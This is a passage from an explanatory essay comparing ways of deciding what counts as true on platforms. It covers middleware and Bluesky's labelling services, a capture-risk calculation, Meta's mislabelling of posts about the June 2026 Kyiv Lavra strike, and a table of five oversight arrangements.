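All of these arrangements leave the reader with whichever arbiter the platform chooses. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed letting users choose their own in the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. Users would do this through "middleware", software from an outside provider that filters, ranks or labels what they see on a platform. One reader might choose a service run by a newspaper, and another a service run by a university or a church. Each provider would write its own standard. The government might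 have to require platforms to open their systems to these providers, but it would not have to decide which posts are true.

Fukuyama and colleagues worried most about a few companies having so much power over public debate. Middleware would spread that power out, but it would not necessarily make anyone better informed. Fukuyama and colleagues accepted that some people would choose services that confirm what they already think.

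Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford who is sympathetic to the idea, raised several practical problems in 2021. It is unclear who would pay the providers, and each would have to repeat expensive work, such as judging posts in dozens of languages. Privacy is also a problem, because a service that filters someone's Facebook feed has to read posts that friends shared only with that person.

Bluesky largely avoids the privacy problem because posts there are public. Since March 2024, anyone has been able to run a labelling service, which attaches labels to posts or accounts. Subscribers decide for each kind of label whether to ignore it, see a warning or hide the post. The labels are public, so a researcher can count what a service has labelled, though its reasons may remain private. Someone who objects to a label can appeal, but only to the service that applied it. Users of Bluesky's official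 app cannot turn off the company's own moderation, so they are still subject to an arbiter they did not choose.

Suppose 1,000 people see a false claim that flatters one party. If they can choose their own labelling service, and 400 choose one that never labels such claims while the other 600 choose services that do, 400 people miss the correction. If everyone has to use the same service, and there is a probability p that somebody has captured it and stopped it from labelling such claims, an average of 1,000 × p people miss the correction. Fewer people miss it with the single service as long as p is below 40%.

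For most claims and most platforms, 40% seems too high a value for p, which favours a shared arbiter. But the average doesn't show that the two arrangements fail differently. Under free choice, there are always some people who lack the correction and others who have it and can point it out, whereas if a single service is captured, nobody has it. Someone who fears a rare disaster more than a steady loss could reasonably prefer free choice even if p is only 10%.

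It is uncertain how many people would end up among the 400. In He and colleagues' experiment, most people picked the chatbot that shared their politics, as research on selective exposure would predict, but they had no neutral option. The loss is also smaller if those 400 would have dismissed a shared label anyway. The experiments on warning labels suggest that most would not have, since labels reduced sharing even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Bluesky's design, a common layer with optional ones on top, is probably the safest, as long as the common layer sticks to matters such as fake images, on which people of different politics can accept the same evidence.

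### Who got the Kyiv posts wrong

Early on 15 June 2026, a Russian drone hit the cathedral of the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a famous monastery, during a mass attack on the city. Nataliia Shknieieva, who lives in Sydney, shared the news on Facebook. She soon received a notice that Meta's fact-checking partner had judged her post false. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026), a July report from the Australian broadcaster, found that other Ukrainians in Australia had received the same notice. The attack was real, so a professional fact-checker appeared to have made a serious mistake.

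The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) traced the labels to a fact-check by AFP, which had examined three images. Two seemed to show photographers setting up equipment outside the monastery before the strike, and Russian propaganda channels used them to claim that Ukraine had staged the strike. The third showed the cathedral in flames at night. A church spokesman had posted it during the attack after someone sent it to him, and many Ukrainian outlets republished it. In all three images, a detection tool found a watermark that indicates AI generation or editing.

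Posts with the third image, including one by the Kyiv Independent, are therefore a hard case, because the fire was real but the picture of it was probably fake. Readers can't tell from a "false information" label whether it refers to the fire or the picture. Meta's programme has a separate "Altered" rating, which seems to fit this image.

Posts with authentic photographs are much easier to judge. Meta's system also attached AFP's rating to these, which Meta told the Kyiv Independent was a technical error. AFP had not called those photographs fake. Meta's description of its programme limits automatic labels to content that is identical or almost identical to what a fact-checker has rated, so the labels on accurate posts broke that rule. On this evidence the error was Meta's, although the notice to users named AFP.

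Meta removed the ratings, and the affected posts appeared to be back to normal when the Kyiv Independent published its article. This did not undo all the damage, because while the labels were up Meta had ranked the posts lower, stopped recommending them and in some cases cut off their advertising income. The news was also old by then. The Kyiv Independent had received its own label on 25 June, ten days after the strike. One Ukrainian academic had suspected a deliberate operation to hide evidence of Russian war crimes. There is no sign of one, but "a technical error" is too vague an explanation to persuade anyone who believes there was. Meta could have published the number of posts affected, the dates and the fault in the matching system.

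The usual appeal process doesn't suit this kind of error. A publisher can dispute a rating by explaining why it was inaccurate, or correct the story, and a successful dispute removes the penalty, according to Social News Desk's *Navigating Facebook’s New Fact-Checking System*, an undated guide for newsrooms. But AFP's verdict on its three images may have been sound, and the mistake was that Meta's software applied it in the wrong place. The IFCN doesn't handle disputes over individual fact-checks on platforms either.

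Handling appeals one at a time also leaves most copies of an automated mistake uncorrected. Suppose software matches one fact-check to 10,000 posts and 2% of the matches are wrong, so 200 posts get wrong labels. If one in 20 owners of those posts appeals and every appeal succeeds, Meta fixes ten posts and leaves 190. When an appeal reveals a matching error, the platform should therefore recheck every post matched to that fact-check.

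In some cases, Meta's users can also turn to the Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not, and it takes very few cases. The Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated war video without a "High Risk AI" label, so it can correct a missing warning as well as a wrong penalty. In the same decision, it warned that during recent crises people had passed off fakes as authentic and dismissed authentic material as fake, much as happened with the monastery. The board told Meta in March that Community Notes could not adequately replace professional fact-checkers outside the United States, as the Buenos Aires Times notes, but Meta began its Latin American test six months later.

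The Kyiv labels were one of several failures. In the fall of 2026 Meta's platforms wrongly restricted the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Each correction may have been quick enough for the account concerned. But similar errors recurred, and an appeals process that handles one post at a time can't measure how often the system fails when nobody famous complains.

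### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who can inspect it | Who can overturn a verdict | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Fact-checkers, by vote | Anyone can read the code and approved applications | The fact-checker; the IFCN can only discipline or expel it | A platform uses its money to limit what members check; members protect one another |
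| Company rules | The AI company | Anyone can read published rules and test the model's answers; only the company can see the training | The company | The owner rewrites the rules, or keeps the text and ignores it |
| Outside evaluation | Each tester | Anyone, if the tester publishes its questions and scoring | Nobody at present; under *Truthful AI*, a body that rules on complaints | Politicians control an official certifier; testers favour results that help their own business |
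| User-chosen layers | Each labelling service | Anyone can see Bluesky's labels, though not always the reasons | The service; a subscriber can also leave it | Partisans run popular services, and readers choose the ones that agree with them |
| Correction and appeal | The platform, with fact-checkers for the original rating | Anyone can read the policy; only the platform can see how its software matches posts | The fact-checker or the platform; for some Meta cases, the Oversight Board | The platform decides what people may appeal; organised groups flood the system with complaints |
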